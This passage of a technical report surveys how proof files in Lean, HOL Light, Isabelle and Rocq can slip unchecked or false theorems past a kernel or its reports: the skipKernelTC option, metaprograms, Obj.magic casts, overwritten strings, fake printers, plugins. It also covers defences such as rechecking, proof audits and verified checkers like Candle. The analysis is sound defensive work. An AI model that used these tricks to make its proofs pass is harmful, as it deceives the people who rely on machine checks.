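A metaprogram can also change what the user's commands do without changing the table. Commands such as `def` and `#print axioms` are syntax with Lean code attached, and a file can attach different code. Carneiro called this "really easy" and concluded that in an adversarial setting nobody can trust what they see in regular use. An overridden `#print axioms` could print a reassuring message for every theorem without reading the table.

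A safeguard that runs in the same file has the same weakness. When Morrison suggested a `#replay` command that users could run interactively, Carneiro answered, "assuming it's not overridden". In Baliuka's thread, Wieser had recommended loading the suspicious file from another Lean program and extracting the proof there, without using the file's own syntax. This avoids redefined commands, but the second program must still check the entries, because a false entry looks the same as a valid one from outside.

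Even a genuine `#print axioms` report does not come from the kernel. Rute argued in 2025 that a proper checker should not rely on this command or on `collectAxioms`, the function behind it, because both are user-interface code. `collectAxioms` has also had bugs, one of which developers fixed in Lean 4.23.0 (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.23.0*, 2025).

A cheat may not need to override the command. Jason Yuen declared `False` as an axiom under a name that looks exactly like `propext`, one of the three standard axioms, but has a Greek omicron in place of the o. The command's report on his proof of 2 + 2 = 5 is accurate but looks harmless. Yuen noted that a computer comparing the names would detect the difference.

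### The option that skips the kernel

Unlike the methods described so far, which all need a metaprogram, the option `debug.skipKernelTC` (TC stands for type checking) needs only a line of text. According to Lean's API documentation, the option applies to `addDecl`, the normal function for adding declarations, so when a user turns it on, `addDecl` adds the declarations that follow to the environment without the kernel's check. The elaborator still runs and reports the errors it finds.

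According to the documentation, unchecked additions are meant as a temporary workaround for performance problems in the kernel. RexWang (2025) reported one such problem in *Lean 4.22.0 performance regression with kernel type checking*. A short proof about the squares of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 took seconds in older versions of Lean and about 84 seconds from version 4.22.0 on. RexWang relayed Thomas Zhu's note that the proof finishes immediately when the option to skip kernel checking is on, which suggests that the time was spent in the kernel. Zhu also warned that the option can produce false positives and that people should avoid it in practice.

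The Lean Language Reference is stricter and does not count a proof that uses the option as honest. The two positions are compatible if the first is about diagnosing a slow proof and the second is about a finished file. There is no good reason to leave the option on in a proof that someone else is supposed to believe.

Sonny's test file, described earlier, built cleanly with an empty axiom report, and neither result showed that the option was on. The report misses the skipped theorem, as it misses `falso`, because the record is labeled "theorem". Lean's recheck tool and the separate Rust kernel both rejected the file. This was the only one of Sonny's seven files whose flaw could not be found without rechecking the stored proof.

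Turning the option off later in the file doesn't make Lean check the declarations it skipped, so an author could turn it on for a single lemma. A text search for the option's name would find such a file, but would miss one whose metaprogram directly calls the function that adds declarations without checking them.

### The trust level

Limperg warned that setting Lean's command-line trust level to 0 with `--trust=0` doesn't help against the inserted theorem. Carneiro went further, saying the setting "does absolutely nothing in lean 4".

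The trust level argument gets its name from earlier versions of Lean. In *lean env*, a C header file from Lean 2, de Moura documented that at level 0 Lean rechecked all imported modules and rejected declarations that contained macros. These macros were special terms that the kernel evaluated with built-in code, not the macros that users write in Lean 4. At a high trust level, Lean accepted the macros and skipped the recheck. According to Carneiro, the setting still affected how Lean 3 unfolded macros, but in Lean 4 the argument seemed to be a leftover.

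According to Carneiro, setting Lean's trust level to 0 did not make the kernel check imported constants, at least in 2023. A reader of Lean's API documentation could easily think it does, because in February 2026 the documentation still had a `trustLevel` field with a comment that the kernel assumes imported constants are type-correct when the level is above zero. Even the old Lean 2 behaviour would have missed `falso`, because it covered only imported modules and Limperg inserted `falso` in the same file as the theorem that cites it.

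### Why honest code needs this access

Adjedj proposed making `addDecl` the only way for users to change the table, so that every addition would pass through the kernel. Topaz objected that part of Lean 4's appeal is that "you as a user have control over everything", although he agreed that this control should not extend to adding a proof of `False`.

According to Wieser, one practical reason for allowing unchecked additions is that they let a program save an environment and load it again without rechecking everything in it. Lean does this with every import. It would be too slow for everyday work if it sent all of Mathlib through the kernel whenever someone opened a file. When Morrison added a mode to lean4checker that rebuilds the entire environment from scratch, the announcement warned users to expect a wait.

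Many tactics and commands also need to change the environment for reasons unrelated to theorems, such as registering a `simp` rule. In 2023, they received the same kind of environment value that Limperg's command edited.

The open interface also made it easier to write checkers. Ullrich pointed out that a small Lean program could load the stored declarations and send them back through the kernel without running any metaprograms. Three days after Limperg's post, Morrison released such a program, which was about 200 lines long, not counting the kernel.

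### Changes to the interface since 2023

The first change came quickly. Developers made the environment's constructor and its low-level `add` function private and added a `replay` function as a safer alternative, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.2.0* (2023), dated 31 October. Limperg's command built its edited environment directly, so it would no longer compile as written. Böving thought the change made the trick much harder to perform unnoticed. Carneiro thought that a private constructor only approximates an abstract data type, and that Lean's type system is "not airtight enough to hang system soundness on".

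A larger redesign followed, for speed. The March 2025 release notes for Lean v4.17.0 announced that the kernel could now check proofs while the elaborator worked on the rest of the file. The same release split the environment in two. The inner part, `Lean.Kernel.Environment`, contains the table that the kernel uses and grows by one declaration at a time. The outer part, `Lean.Environment`, also tracks declarations that the elaborator is still working on.

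If theorem B cites theorem A, the elaborator can work on B once it has A's statement, while A's proof is still in progress. The kernel later receives A and B in order. Since version 4.33.0, search tactics such as `apply?` no longer wait for the kernel to finish with earlier theorems in the file (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.0*). A legitimate theorem can therefore be used before the kernel has checked it. This is harmless as long as the check follows, but a name's presence in the outer environment no longer means that the kernel has accepted the declaration.

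Lean's module system lets a library hide its proofs from the files that import it, and an imported theorem then appears in the table as an axiom. Robin Arnez explained in *theorem vs axiom elaborating difference* (Mayorov, 2026) that `#print axioms` gave an error under the module system at that time. Without the error, it would have reported every imported theorem as an axiom.

The label alone no longer shows whether such an entry began as a theorem, so `addDecl` stores the original kind separately. Lean's documentation warns that this information "may be inaccurate if that function was circumvented". The stored kind records how the entry was declared and does not show that the kernel checked it. A newer copy of the documentation, from May 2026, describes `addDecl` as adding each declaration to a private scope and deriving a public version from it. The `debug.skipKernelTC` option still applies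 to the function Lean uses for this.

Several routes to an unchecked entry remain in the documented interface of 2026:

- A file can turn on `debug.skipKernelTC`.
- A metaprogram can call `addDeclCore` with its check turned off, or use the kernel's function for unchecked additions.
- A metaprogram can take the inner environment out of the outer one, change its table and put it back. Böving outlined this to Inoue in October 2025. He said that the asynchronous design had made it a bit harder, and that he could not say offhand how to put it into action.

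A proof file can also redefine commands, which requires no access to the table. As of December 2026, The Lean Language Reference still listed metaprograms that "add unchecked theorems" among the things a recheck catches.

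## HOL Light: proof files that are OCaml programs

A HOL Light proof file is an ordinary OCaml program, whereas a Lean file needs a metaprogram to edit the table of accepted theorems. The user loads HOL Light into the OCaml *top level*, an interactive loop that reads a piece of code, runs it and prints the result. Harrison and Lee describe this loop as the usual way to use the system. The user loads proof files into the same loop, and these files can contain any other OCaml code between lemmas.

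Large projects rely on this freedom. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams counts around 450,000 lines of OCaml in the main part of Flyspeck, the project that formalised Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Many of its files mix proofs with tactics that the contributors wrote as they went along.

*fusion.ml*, the source file of HOL Light's small kernel (Harrison, 2012), declares terms as a *private* type, so other code can read them and take them apart but can build them only by calling the kernel. Theorems have the abstract type `thm`, so other code must call the kernel even to look inside them.

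Harrison compares this arrangement to an operating system, where only the kernel runs in privileged mode. The comparison overstates OCaml's protection, because a processor enforces privileged mode against hostile programs, whereas OCaml's type checker is meant to catch programmers' mistakes, and the language includes ways around it. The ML of the original LCF was stricter. According to Makarius, it had no system access, no mutable strings and no holes in its type system.

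### What OCaml code can do to a theorem

HOL Light keeps a list of its axioms, which a user can print at the end of a session. The list covers the whole session because a theorem value stores its assumptions and conclusion but not the axioms used to prove it. The list includes any axiom that a proof file declares, but a file that uses OCaml to get around the kernel adds nothing to it.

The most direct way around the kernel is `Obj.magic`, a function that returns its argument unchanged but lets OCaml treat it as whatever type the surrounding code expects. Adams notes that a file can use it to create arbitrary theorems without the kernel. HOL Light relies on OCaml to enforce its types, and it has no defence against a function that bypasses them. In October 2025, HOL Light's README still gave the OCaml top level as the system's front end, and `Obj.magic` is available there.

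Mutable strings were a subtler problem. HOL Light identifies a constant by its name, stored as a string, and older versions of OCaml let any program overwrite the letters of a string. Adams used this to prove `F`, HOL Light's constant for falsehood. Adams's code takes the theorem `|- T`, where `T` is truth, and changes the letter in the constant's stored name to F. It then passes the altered theorem to the kernel with the trivial equation `F = F`. The names now match, so the kernel returns a new theorem, `|- F`. The `F` in this theorem comes from the equation, not the altered string, so the theorem remains `|- F` when the code changes the string back to T. The code makes only ordinary calls to the kernel, and nothing in the session shows what happened.

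The premise about types fails here too, because code outside the kernel altered a theorem. Adams thought this could even happen by accident, in an automatic proof routine that handles strings clumsily.

OCaml has since closed this route by making strings immutable. Version 4.02 introduced this as an option, version 4.06 made it the default in 2017, and version 5.0 made it compulsory. HOL Light gets the fix from the compiler, so a reader's protection depends on which compiler they install. HOL Light's README mentions that its author prefers the option from version 4.02 on, but OCaml's package page for HOL Light 3.1.0, *hol_light*, also lists compilers older than 4.06 as acceptable. In OCaml 5, a program can still write to a string through a conversion function marked as unsafe, which makes the attack about as easy to notice as a call to `Obj.magic`.

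OCaml programs can also call functions written in C. The programmer declares the function's OCaml type, and OCaml doesn't check the declaration against the C code. Such a function can return anything as a theorem, or overwrite the memory where a theorem is stored, without changing the axiom list. HOL Light doesn't prevent this either, and some users need compiled add-ons. One of the three tools the README suggests for saving a session to disk is a compiled library that the user loads into the running top level.

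Faults in OCaml's runtime matter for the same reason, although they bear on the premise about the compiler. OCaml's *Platform Newsletter* (2026) reported that the February releases had hardened `Marshal`, the module that turns stored bytes back into OCaml values, against malicious input. Version 4.14.3 also fixed memory corruption and a fault in compiling certain array accesses that dated from version 4.04. These were bugs in OCaml rather than HOL Light, but HOL Light runs on OCaml 4.14 and keeps its theorems in memory that the OCaml runtime manages.

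A file can also leave the kernel unchanged and reuse its names. In OCaml, a later definition hides an earlier one with the same name, so a file can define a second kernel with its own `thm` type and no restrictions on creating theorems. The two types remain distinct, and passing a value of the false type to a function compiled for the real one causes a type error. But the top level prints `thm` for both, and the file can define new versions of whatever functions it needs. This breaks the premise that the printed report is accurate. The real kernel's axiom list gains no entries, and the file can also hide the function that prints it.

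Replacing the printer has a similar effect with less work. A false printer could show a harmless theorem as the Riemann hypothesis. It could also disguise a new axiom, because HOL Light returns axioms as ordinary theorems and displays them the same way. Adams regards both kinds of replacement as essentially unavoidable when users can extend the prover and the language doesn't protect key components from being overwritten. Users can still make both kinds of replacement in the current system.

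### Wiedijk's test for printers

HOL Light's original printer could also mislead readers. Adams named a variable `!y. y`, where `!` is HOL Light's symbol for "for all". The trivially true theorem that some x equals this variable then appeared as `?x. !y. y = x`, which seems to mean that a single number equals every number. The printer also left out type annotations, so a statement that holds only for a type with one element could look as if it held for every type.

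Freek Wiedijk proposed a test for such faults and named it *Pollack-consistency*, after Pollack, who made the argument about reading machine-checked proofs. In a message to the Isabelle mailing list, Kubota gives the definition as a system's "being able to correctly parse formulas that it printed itself". HOL Light fails this test on the oddly named variable. If a user copies the printed `?x. !y. y = x` and types it back, the parser produces the false statement instead of the one the kernel proved. Wiedijk also found failures in Isabelle and other systems.

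The test is useful because a computer can run it, but a system could pass and still mislead readers. If it printed "true" as "false" and also read "false" as "true", every formula would still be unchanged after being printed and read back. A reader needs the display to be faithful as well as consistent, and a program can't fully test faithfulness because it depends on what the symbols mean to the reader.

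### HOL Zero

Adams wrote HOL Zero, also in OCaml, with these faults in mind. It is a small prover meant mainly for checking proofs from other HOL systems. Its kernel copies strings where needed, so overwriting the original doesn't change a theorem. It displays formulas unambiguously and records all axioms, definitions and display settings where a user can query them. HOL Light didn't record type definitions in its state, so an auditor had to look for them in the proof files.

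The whole trusted part of HOL Zero is around 3,900 lines, compared with 2,300 for HOL Light, counted the same way. Adams offered $100 to anyone who found a flaw in its logic or display. As of 2016, the most recent flaw on the published list dated from 2011. The lack of later entries is modest evidence of reliability, since the prize was small and few people used the system.

The remaining known gap was that a user's code could still replace trusted components with false ones. In a 2012 mailing-list exchange that included Matthias Schmalz, Adams had already conceded that little can be done about some weaknesses of the host language, or about overwritten printers, "if an ML toplevel is allowed". Careful programming of the kernel doesn't solve this problem, but the problem matters much less if HOL Zero never runs the author's code.

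### Auditing Flyspeck

Flyspeck depended on outside contributors. Hales divided the main mathematical text into about 700 lemmas, attached a cash bounty to each, and reran the files they submitted. A file could contain anything as long as it added no axioms and stored the agreed lemma under the agreed name. About ten people had work accepted. As far as is known, none of them cheated, but a contributor could have met both conditions by using a cast to create the lemma without proving it.

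Adams took a real extract from Flyspeck, altered it so that HOL Light accepted a false theorem, and printed it with a challenge to readers to find out how. The extract never mentions `Obj.magic`. One line gives the name `x` to data made up of the number 0 and the equation x⁴ = x², and a later list of facts for simplifying an expression includes `eval "x"`.

The trick depends on `eval`, a function defined in Flyspeck's own support files. It runs text as OCaml code and uses `Obj.magic` to return the result as whatever type the caller needs. OCaml stores the number 0 the same way as an empty list of assumptions, and the wrapper around Adams's data the same way as the wrapper around a theorem. When the proof called `eval` where it needed a theorem, it got one stating x⁴ = x² with no assumptions. Setting x to 2 gives the contradiction 16 = 4, so a contributor could have used this theorem to prove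 every remaining lemma in exactly the agreed form.

A search of the submitted file for dangerous functions would find nothing, and a search for `eval` would turn up more than 30 unrelated uses of the name in other Flyspeck files. Adams concluded that nobody should have to establish a project's soundness by reading its proof files. He proposed a *proof audit* in three stages:

1. Run the project in its original prover and identify the final theorem.
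2. Record the basic inferences as data, and replay them in a trusted prover.
3. In the trusted prover, examine the display settings, the axioms, the final statement and every definition on which it depends.

The author's OCaml code runs only in the first two stages, in a copy of HOL Light that nobody needs to trust. The trusted prover receives a list of inferences, which can't redefine a printer or cast a value, so Adams considers even HOL Light an acceptable target. Nobody needs to trust the recorder either, as long as the target shows which theorem it has checked. A faulty or corrupted recording would either fail or prove a statement that the auditor can see is the wrong one.

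Adams tried the process on Flyspeck's main text, a proof of about 1.3 billion primitive steps. It took around 3.5 hours to run normally and about 7 with recording. The compressed recording was 159 MB. HOL Zero replayed it in about 6 hours and HOL Light in just over half an hour. Neither replay showed any added axioms, and both displayed the same final theorem as the original session. The doctored extract would have failed at the second stage. Its cast does not work in the version of HOL Light that records proofs, presumably because that version lays out theorems differently in memory.

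The audit supports the main text of Flyspeck but not the whole project. The theorem Adams checked assumes three other results, including about 23,000 inequalities that took roughly 5,000 hours to prove in some 600 separate sessions. Adams read the statement of the conjecture and the definition of a sphere packing, and left the other definitions for a full audit. He had also worked on Flyspeck, so the audit was not independent by his own standard.

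### Recording proofs for another checker

Several tools can record HOL Light proofs. OpenTheory is a common file format that lets HOL systems exchange them. By Adams's figures, recording in this format added about 140% to the running time and required annotated proof files, which existed for only about a third of HOL Light's standard library. Common HOL, Adams's own format, added about 55% for the standard library, but its exporter was proprietary. Cezary Kaliszyk and Alexander Krauss built a way to import the proofs into Isabelle that could handle an incomplete version of Flyspeck's main text.

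HOLTrace's *ML REPL* (2025) describes a converter that turns a recorded proof into OCaml commands, which are essentially a series of kernel calls. A fresh HOL Light session runs the commands and prints each lemma. The commands check definitions against those already in the session and accept no new ones. Because the converter writes this code, not the author of the proof, the reader has to trust the converter with a possibly hostile recording. The converter is a C program, and its documentation warns that it may not be safe on untrusted input and recommends using a virtual machine.

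In *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, Abrahamsson (2022) describes a checker for OpenTheory files that has a machine-checked proof of correctness, down to the machine code that runs. Checking a recorded proof this way avoids OCaml, but the user loses the interactive system. In the thesis, Abrahamsson then asks whether a complete prover that runs user code inside it can have the same guarantee.

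### Candle's guarantee

That prover is Candle, a clone of HOL Light by Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell. It runs on CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler has a machine-checked proof that compiled programs behave as their source code specifies.

Candle builds on earlier proofs about the kernel. Harrison verified the kernel without its rules for definitions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so Harrison added an axiom about larger sets to HOL and proved in that stronger logic that HOL is consistent. Harrison also proved, in HOL itself, that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions in *HOL with Definitions* and produced a CakeML version of the kernel that provably follows the logic. None of these kernel proofs would stop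 a cast or a false printer, because neither requires an error in the kernel.

Candle's main theorem covers the whole running program. If Candle's machine code is loaded correctly, then for any input, including any program code, everything it writes to one particular output channel is the text of a theorem that follows from the rules of higher-order logic in the logical context printed with it. The program also never reaches a state for which CakeML defines no behaviour, although it may stop early if it runs out of memory.

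The theorem is about a single channel because no such guarantee could hold for everything on the screen. Users can print text that looks like a theorem and can install their own printers, as in HOL Light. Candle's kernel therefore has a separate function, `print_thm`, which is the only way user code can write to that channel. The output is hard to read. For example, `|- T` appears as `(Sequent nil (Const T (Tyapp bool)))`, followed by the definitions and types in force. But it is unambiguous, and a program can recover the theorem and its context from it.

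The context is needed because a user can still add axioms. A theorem derived from a false axiom follows from the rules in that context, so a reader has to find the axiom there.

### Why user code cannot break it

The usual argument that an LCF-style prover is sound relies on the type system of its host language. Candle's host language is CakeML, whose formal semantics, the mathematical description of what its programs do, contains almost no type information. Abrahamsson and the other developers therefore proved directly that theorem values stay correct while a program runs.

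A value is called safe if every HOL type and term inside it is well-formed and every theorem inside it has a derivation in the current context. Code is safe if it neither uses the raw constructors for HOL types, terms and theorems nor mentions the kernel's output channel. Safe code can still examine theorems, store them, pass them around and call the kernel.

The central result is that safe code starting with safe values produces only safe values and sends only genuine theorems through the channel, even if it runs forever. Most cases of the proof are routine because most code only moves theorems around. New theorems come only from calls to kernel functions, where the earlier proofs about the kernel apply.

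Those earlier proofs assume that each kernel function receives an argument of the right type, which the untyped semantics can't guarantee. The developers solved this by adding a little code to functions such as `ASSUME` that inspects the form of the argument and ignores the result. In the semantics, this inspection counts as a type check. The compiler later removes it as dead code, so it doesn't slow the prover down.

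The proof also covers the case where a user defines a second type called `thm`. CakeML's semantics gives each new type a number, and the developers proved that later types never reuse the kernel's numbers. Values of the user's type are therefore not kernel theorems, and `print_thm` will not print them.

The interactive loop has to keep unsafe code from running. It parses each input, infers its types, rejects code that breaks the safety rules, compiles the rest to machine code inside the running process, and jumps to it. Users can't call the construct that compiles and runs new code, because CakeML's type system has no type for it. The developers had to prove only that the loop never gets stuck, not that it reads every input as the user intended, so the term parser and the everyday printer can remain unverified and open to change. The compiler's correctness theorem extends these results from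 the source code to the machine code.

### What Candle's users still have to trust

Candle removes the premise about the host language's types, and it replaces trust in the kernel's code and the compiler with a proof. The following remain:

- HOL4, the prover in which the developers checked the proof. It is an LCF-style system that runs on an ordinary, unverified ML implementation.
- The formal definitions behind the main theorem, including the rules of the logic, the format of the printed theorems and the model of the processor.
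- The operating system, the hardware and the C code that connects Candle to the outside world.
- The reader's understanding of the statement, its definitions and any added axioms.

According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, `print_thm` writes to standard output by default, as ordinary program text does. A hostile proof file could therefore print a false theorem in the kernel's format, and a person at the terminal could not tell it from a real one. The main theorem would still be true, since the false line never went through the kernel's channel. For the guarantee to protect against an untrusted file, a user should redirect that channel, which requires editing a C function and rebuilding the system.

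Candle also can't run every HOL Light file unchanged. In 2022, it ran most of the files that HOL Light loads at startup and many from its libraries, after the developers had adapted them. CakeML lacked OCaml's record types and its general-purpose comparison and hashing functions, so the developers rewrote or left out code that used them. Files that depend on casts for legitimate purposes would also need rewriting, including the support file in which Flyspeck defines `eval`.

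## Isabelle, Rocq and ACL2: which shortcuts leave a record

HOL Light keeps one list of axioms for a whole session, and a theorem created with a cast adds nothing to it. Isabelle, Rocq and ACL2 also have ways to skip a proof, but many of these are *recorded shortcuts*, which leave a mark on the theorem that used them and on every later theorem that relies on it. A theorem that used an unrecorded shortcut looks the same as one that was fully proved.

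The mark a shortcut leaves protects a reader only if it reaches every dependent result and the code that took the shortcut can't remove it. Isabelle did not carry the mark to every dependent result until 2019. In all three systems, some host-language code can remove it.

### ML code in Isabelle theories

Isabelle's proof files, called theories, consist mostly of definitions, statements and structured proofs. Users can insert a block of ML code anywhere between these with the command `ML`, or load ML code from another file with `ML_file`. Several other commands also take ML code, as does the proof method `tactic`. *The Isabelle/Isar Implementation* (Wenzel, 2025) describes ML as a standard part of Isabelle, open to both users and developers. Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used version, is itself built from theories and ML code on top of a smaller core.

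Isabelle runs an ML block while it processes the theory, and the block can read and change the theory under construction. It can call the kernel to prove a theorem and then store the result under any name. But it can't store a theorem that the kernel never produced, because `thm` is an abstract type, as in HOL Light. Two more abstract types protect the kernel's input. ML code can build any raw term, but the kernel's rules accept only *certified* terms and types, which have been checked for well-formedness.

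Isabelle also limits the scope of ML definitions. A name that one theory defines exists only in that theory and the theories that import it, and it disappears if the user deletes the ML block that defines it. In HOL Light's top level, a redefined name affects everything the user loads afterwards.

### Oracles and skipped proofs

Isabelle's kernel offers one way to produce theorems without proofs, called an *oracle*. An oracle is an ML function that returns a proposition, which the kernel accepts as if it were an axiom. A user might write one to bring in results from a fast external solver. *Writing an Oracle*, a chapter for Isabelle programmers, recommends the mechanism to readers who want a fast decision procedure and "do not care whether it is sound". The chapter calls this bypassing the kernel, but by this report's definition an oracle is closer to a declared axiom, because Isabelle marks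 the theorems it produces.

When an oracle creates a theorem, Isabelle's kernel stores the oracle's name in the theorem's derivation, the part of a `thm` value that records how the theorem was produced. The command `thm_oracles` traces all of a theorem's dependencies and lists every oracle among them. It takes this information from the theorem values themselves, which ordinary ML code can't alter. Lean's axiom report also follows dependencies, but it relies on labels in a table that metaprograms can edit.

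A setting with three levels controls how much Isabelle stores about a proof. According to Wenzel, level 0 keeps only the names of oracles, level 1 adds the propositions they produced, and level 2 adds full proof terms. ML code in a theory can change the level, but all three levels keep the names.

Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, is also an oracle. Makarius implements it in *Pure/skip_proof.ML* with the identity function, so it turns any proposition into a theorem. The kernel therefore needs no special rule for unfinished proofs, and `sorry` appears in the list under its own oracle name.

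In Isabelle, a user can skip a proof with `sorry` when working interactively, but a batch build rejects it unless the option `quick_and_dirty` is on. Either way, Isabelle records that the theorem depends on an oracle. The reference manual describes the derivation of such a theorem as "tainted" by the oracle call, which `thm_oracles` will show. A successful build therefore rules out skipped proofs only if the reader knows that `quick_and_dirty` was off.

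The option can also cause false alarms. When it is on, Isabelle saves time by skipping some of its own routine proofs, such as those behind function definitions. Suppose a user defines a function that always returns 0 and proves that its values at 5 and 7 are equal. In a quick-and-dirty build, that theorem can carry the mark for a skipped proof even though the user never wrote `sorry`.

### The gap that closed in 2019

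For about two decades, Isabelle did not mark every result that depended on an oracle. In *oracle/thm dependencies for class instantiations*, Makarius (2019) announced that the kernel now recorded oracles accurately, including in type-class reasoning. Makarius traced the unfinished work back to the addition of type-class inference in 1994, oracles in 1996 and proof terms in 2001.

A type class in Isabelle is a set of types that share a property. An *instance* declaration adds a type to the class once the user has proved that the type has the property. Makarius's test file defines a class of types that have only one element. It introduces a new type, adds it to the class with `sorry` in place of the proof, and derives that any two elements are equal. The same declaration for the natural numbers would let a user derive 0 = 1. Before the change, the mark from `sorry` did not properly reach theorems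 that relied on such an instance, because the kernel used class membership implicitly when it filled in type variables. Tracking these steps slowed Isabelle by 2 to 10 percent.

The kernel's other records about classes also matter for soundness. Wenzel gives the example of a class with a contradictory requirement, that every element differ from itself. A user can prove a theorem about this class whose statement is just `False`. The kernel attaches a condition, not shown in the statement, that some type belongs to the class. No type can, so the theorem is harmless. But an instance declaration with a skipped proof would satisfy the condition, and then only the oracle mark would show that something was wrong.

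### What an empty oracle list leaves out

The command lists oracles but not axioms, so a theory can declare 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom, use it in proofs, and still show an empty list. *Isabelle/STARK* (2026), a formalisation of a family of cryptographic proof systems, warns that an empty oracle list doesn't mean the logic is free of axioms, and comes with a separate inventory of them. Such an inventory is long because Isabelle treats each definition as an axiom that equates the new constant with its meaning, so a false axiom is harder to spot than in Lean, where most theorems depend on at most three axioms. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), a study of Gödel's ontological argument in both systems, uses one command to list the postulates behind a theorem in Lean, but has to extract them from the recorded proof in Isabelle.

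Definitions allow another shortcut. Isabelle normally records which constants a definition depends on, so that it can reject circular ones. Wenzel documents an ML function for adding definitions that has an `unchecked` option, which turns this record off. With the option on, a file could define c as "not d" and d as c, which makes c equivalent to its own negation. Any statement can then be proved without an oracle. A full inventory of axioms would include the two definitions, but they would look like ordinary ones, and a reader would have to notice that they are circular.

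As in HOL Light, a file can also change how the system prints terms, and the oracle list doesn't show this either.

Assumptions can instead go into the statement, where they are hardest to miss. *Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems* (2026) describes a proof written with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The proof assumes several results from the literature, each placed in a *locale*, a named set of assumptions. A theorem in a locale holds only where those assumptions do. The work counted as finished when Isabelle had checked the intended theorem with no omitted proofs or provisional assumptions. That standard covers the shortcuts Isabelle records, but it doesn't exclude ML code that works beneath the type system.

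### Beneath the type system

Isabelle runs on Poly/ML, a compiler and runtime system for Standard ML. Poly/ML's low-level modules include `Foreign`, which calls C functions, and `RunCall`, which gives access to the runtime system and has an unsafe cast much like OCaml's `Obj.magic`. Code that uses these modules could make a theorem from other data. It could also change a genuine theorem in memory. For example, it could delete an oracle's name from the derivation, and `thm_oracles` would then list no oracles.

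Isabelle's developers hid these modules from ordinary ML blocks in March 2016 to make it "harder to disrupt the ML environment" (wenzelm, 2016, *hide critical structures of Poly/ML*). In the 2018 release, *Theory ML_Bootstrap* (Makarius) removes the modules from the global environment and then checks that an attempt to open `RunCall` fails.

Makarius's theory *ML_Bootstrap*, which comes with Isabelle, makes the hidden modules available again so that developers can load Isabelle's own source code inside Isabelle. A comment at the top reads "access to low-level structures!" Any theory can import it, and theories that import that one inherit the access. An auditor can check whether a theorem's theory imports `ML_Bootstrap`, directly or indirectly, which is easier than searching HOL Light files for every disguised cast. But the import is not recorded in the theorems themselves.

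### Proof terms and a verified checker

At the highest recording level, Isabelle's kernel stores a proof term for each theorem. To save space, it omits most type information, which it can reconstruct later. The proof term names the axioms and oracles used, and a question mark stands for any unrecorded part. A theorem made with a cast would also need a valid proof term to pass a checker.

Isabelle's older proof checker ran the steps of a proof term through the same kernel that had produced it. Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, built a checker that does not rely on that kernel. They wrote a precise definition, about 300 lines long, of the logic underlying Isabelle/HOL and Isabelle's other logics. The kernel module for theorems alone has about 2,500 lines, and its use of multiple threads had once caused a soundness problem. They also wrote a function, `check-proof Θ P p`,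 which succeeds only if the theory Θ is well-formed and replaying the proof P gives exactly the proposition p. Their main theorem, proved in Isabelle/HOL, is that whenever the function succeeds, p follows from the axioms of Θ and the hypotheses of P.

Their modified Isabelle calls this checker each time the user proves a named theorem. About 150 lines of unverified ML translate Isabelle's data into the checker's format. The translation rejects any proof that contains an oracle, so the oracle mark stops the check even if no one reads it. The checker takes earlier theorems as axioms, which is safe because it has already approved them. Checking theorems in the order they are proved also rules out circular proofs like the ones that defeated early checks in Lean.

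The checker's main limitation was speed. It checked all 55,000 lines of set theory in the Isabelle distribution in 25 minutes, but took 26 minutes to check 10,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, about 12 percent of the main library. Isabelle/HOL has many more constants, types and classes, which the checker looks up in slow data structures. Most Isabelle projects depend on the main library, so in 2021 the checker could not yet cover them.

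The checker also wouldn't catch every shortcut described above. It takes a theory's definitions as axioms and confirms that they are well-typed, but it doesn't test them for circularity. A proof of the contradiction between c and d would therefore pass, because it follows from the two definitions. A misleading printer would pass too. Nipkow and Roßkopf warn that users must trust the part of Isabelle that turns text into internal data, since they can't examine that data. And because the checker runs in the same process as the theory's ML code, a file with access to `RunCall` could in principle tamper with the checker.

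A separate program that read exported proof terms would avoid that last problem. Isabelle can already export proof terms as structured text, but in 2019 Makarius reported that even the main HOL library still caused problems for such exports. *Proofs Without Nominals* gets independence through more work, by proving every positive result again in Lean. A mistake in one kernel would then go unnoticed only if it also occurred in the other.

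### Rocq: tactics in the file, plugins outside it

In Isabelle, a single text file can contain both the theorem and the ML code. Rocq separates them. A Rocq file can define new tactics in languages such as Ltac, and these tactics build a proof term that the kernel checks when the proof ends. To run OCaml code, a developer normally writes a *plugin*, compiles it separately and loads it with a command in the proof file. A proof that arrives as a single text file can therefore use only plugins that are already on the reader's computer. A whole project, with its own build instructions, can bring new ones. (Rocq also has a special interactive version in which the command `Drop` switches to an OCaml prompt.)

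Rocq's design does not prevent plugins from getting around the type checker. Jason Hu, concerned about the growing use of AI agents, asked on the Rocq forum whether Rocq has interfaces that allow this, as Lean does, and was inclined to think that its design prevented it (*Surveying kernel vulnerabilities via non-proof term ways*). *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), written for official security evaluations by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria, warns that a plugin can "trick the kernel into accepting ill-formed terms". A plugin can also change data after the kernel has checked it. The programming interface of Rocq 9.2 still includes functions that overwrite a module in the environment, one of them with the comment "do not use". Nothing in the environment marks a theorem that a plugin has altered in this way.

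ANSSI's rules therefore require evaluators to review the OCaml code of any third-party library that a project loads, even if the proofs don't seem to use it. Developers may use the plugins in Rocq's standard library without restriction.

Files without plugins are not completely safe either. In the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, one participant explained that a strange enough term can corrupt memory in the part of Rocq that fills in missing types. The kernel shares that memory and has no protection against the corruption. The participant called it a safety bug that the developers need to fix.

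### Flags that Rocq remembers

Rocq lets a file turn off three of the kernel's checks:

- The guard check rejects recursive functions that might never finish. Without it, a user could define a function that only calls itself, and declare that it returns a proof of `False`.
- The positivity check restricts how an inductive type can refer to itself. Without it, a type could encode the same kind of endless loop.
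- The universe check arranges types in levels, so that no type of all types contains itself. Without it, a relative of Russell's paradox gives a contradiction.

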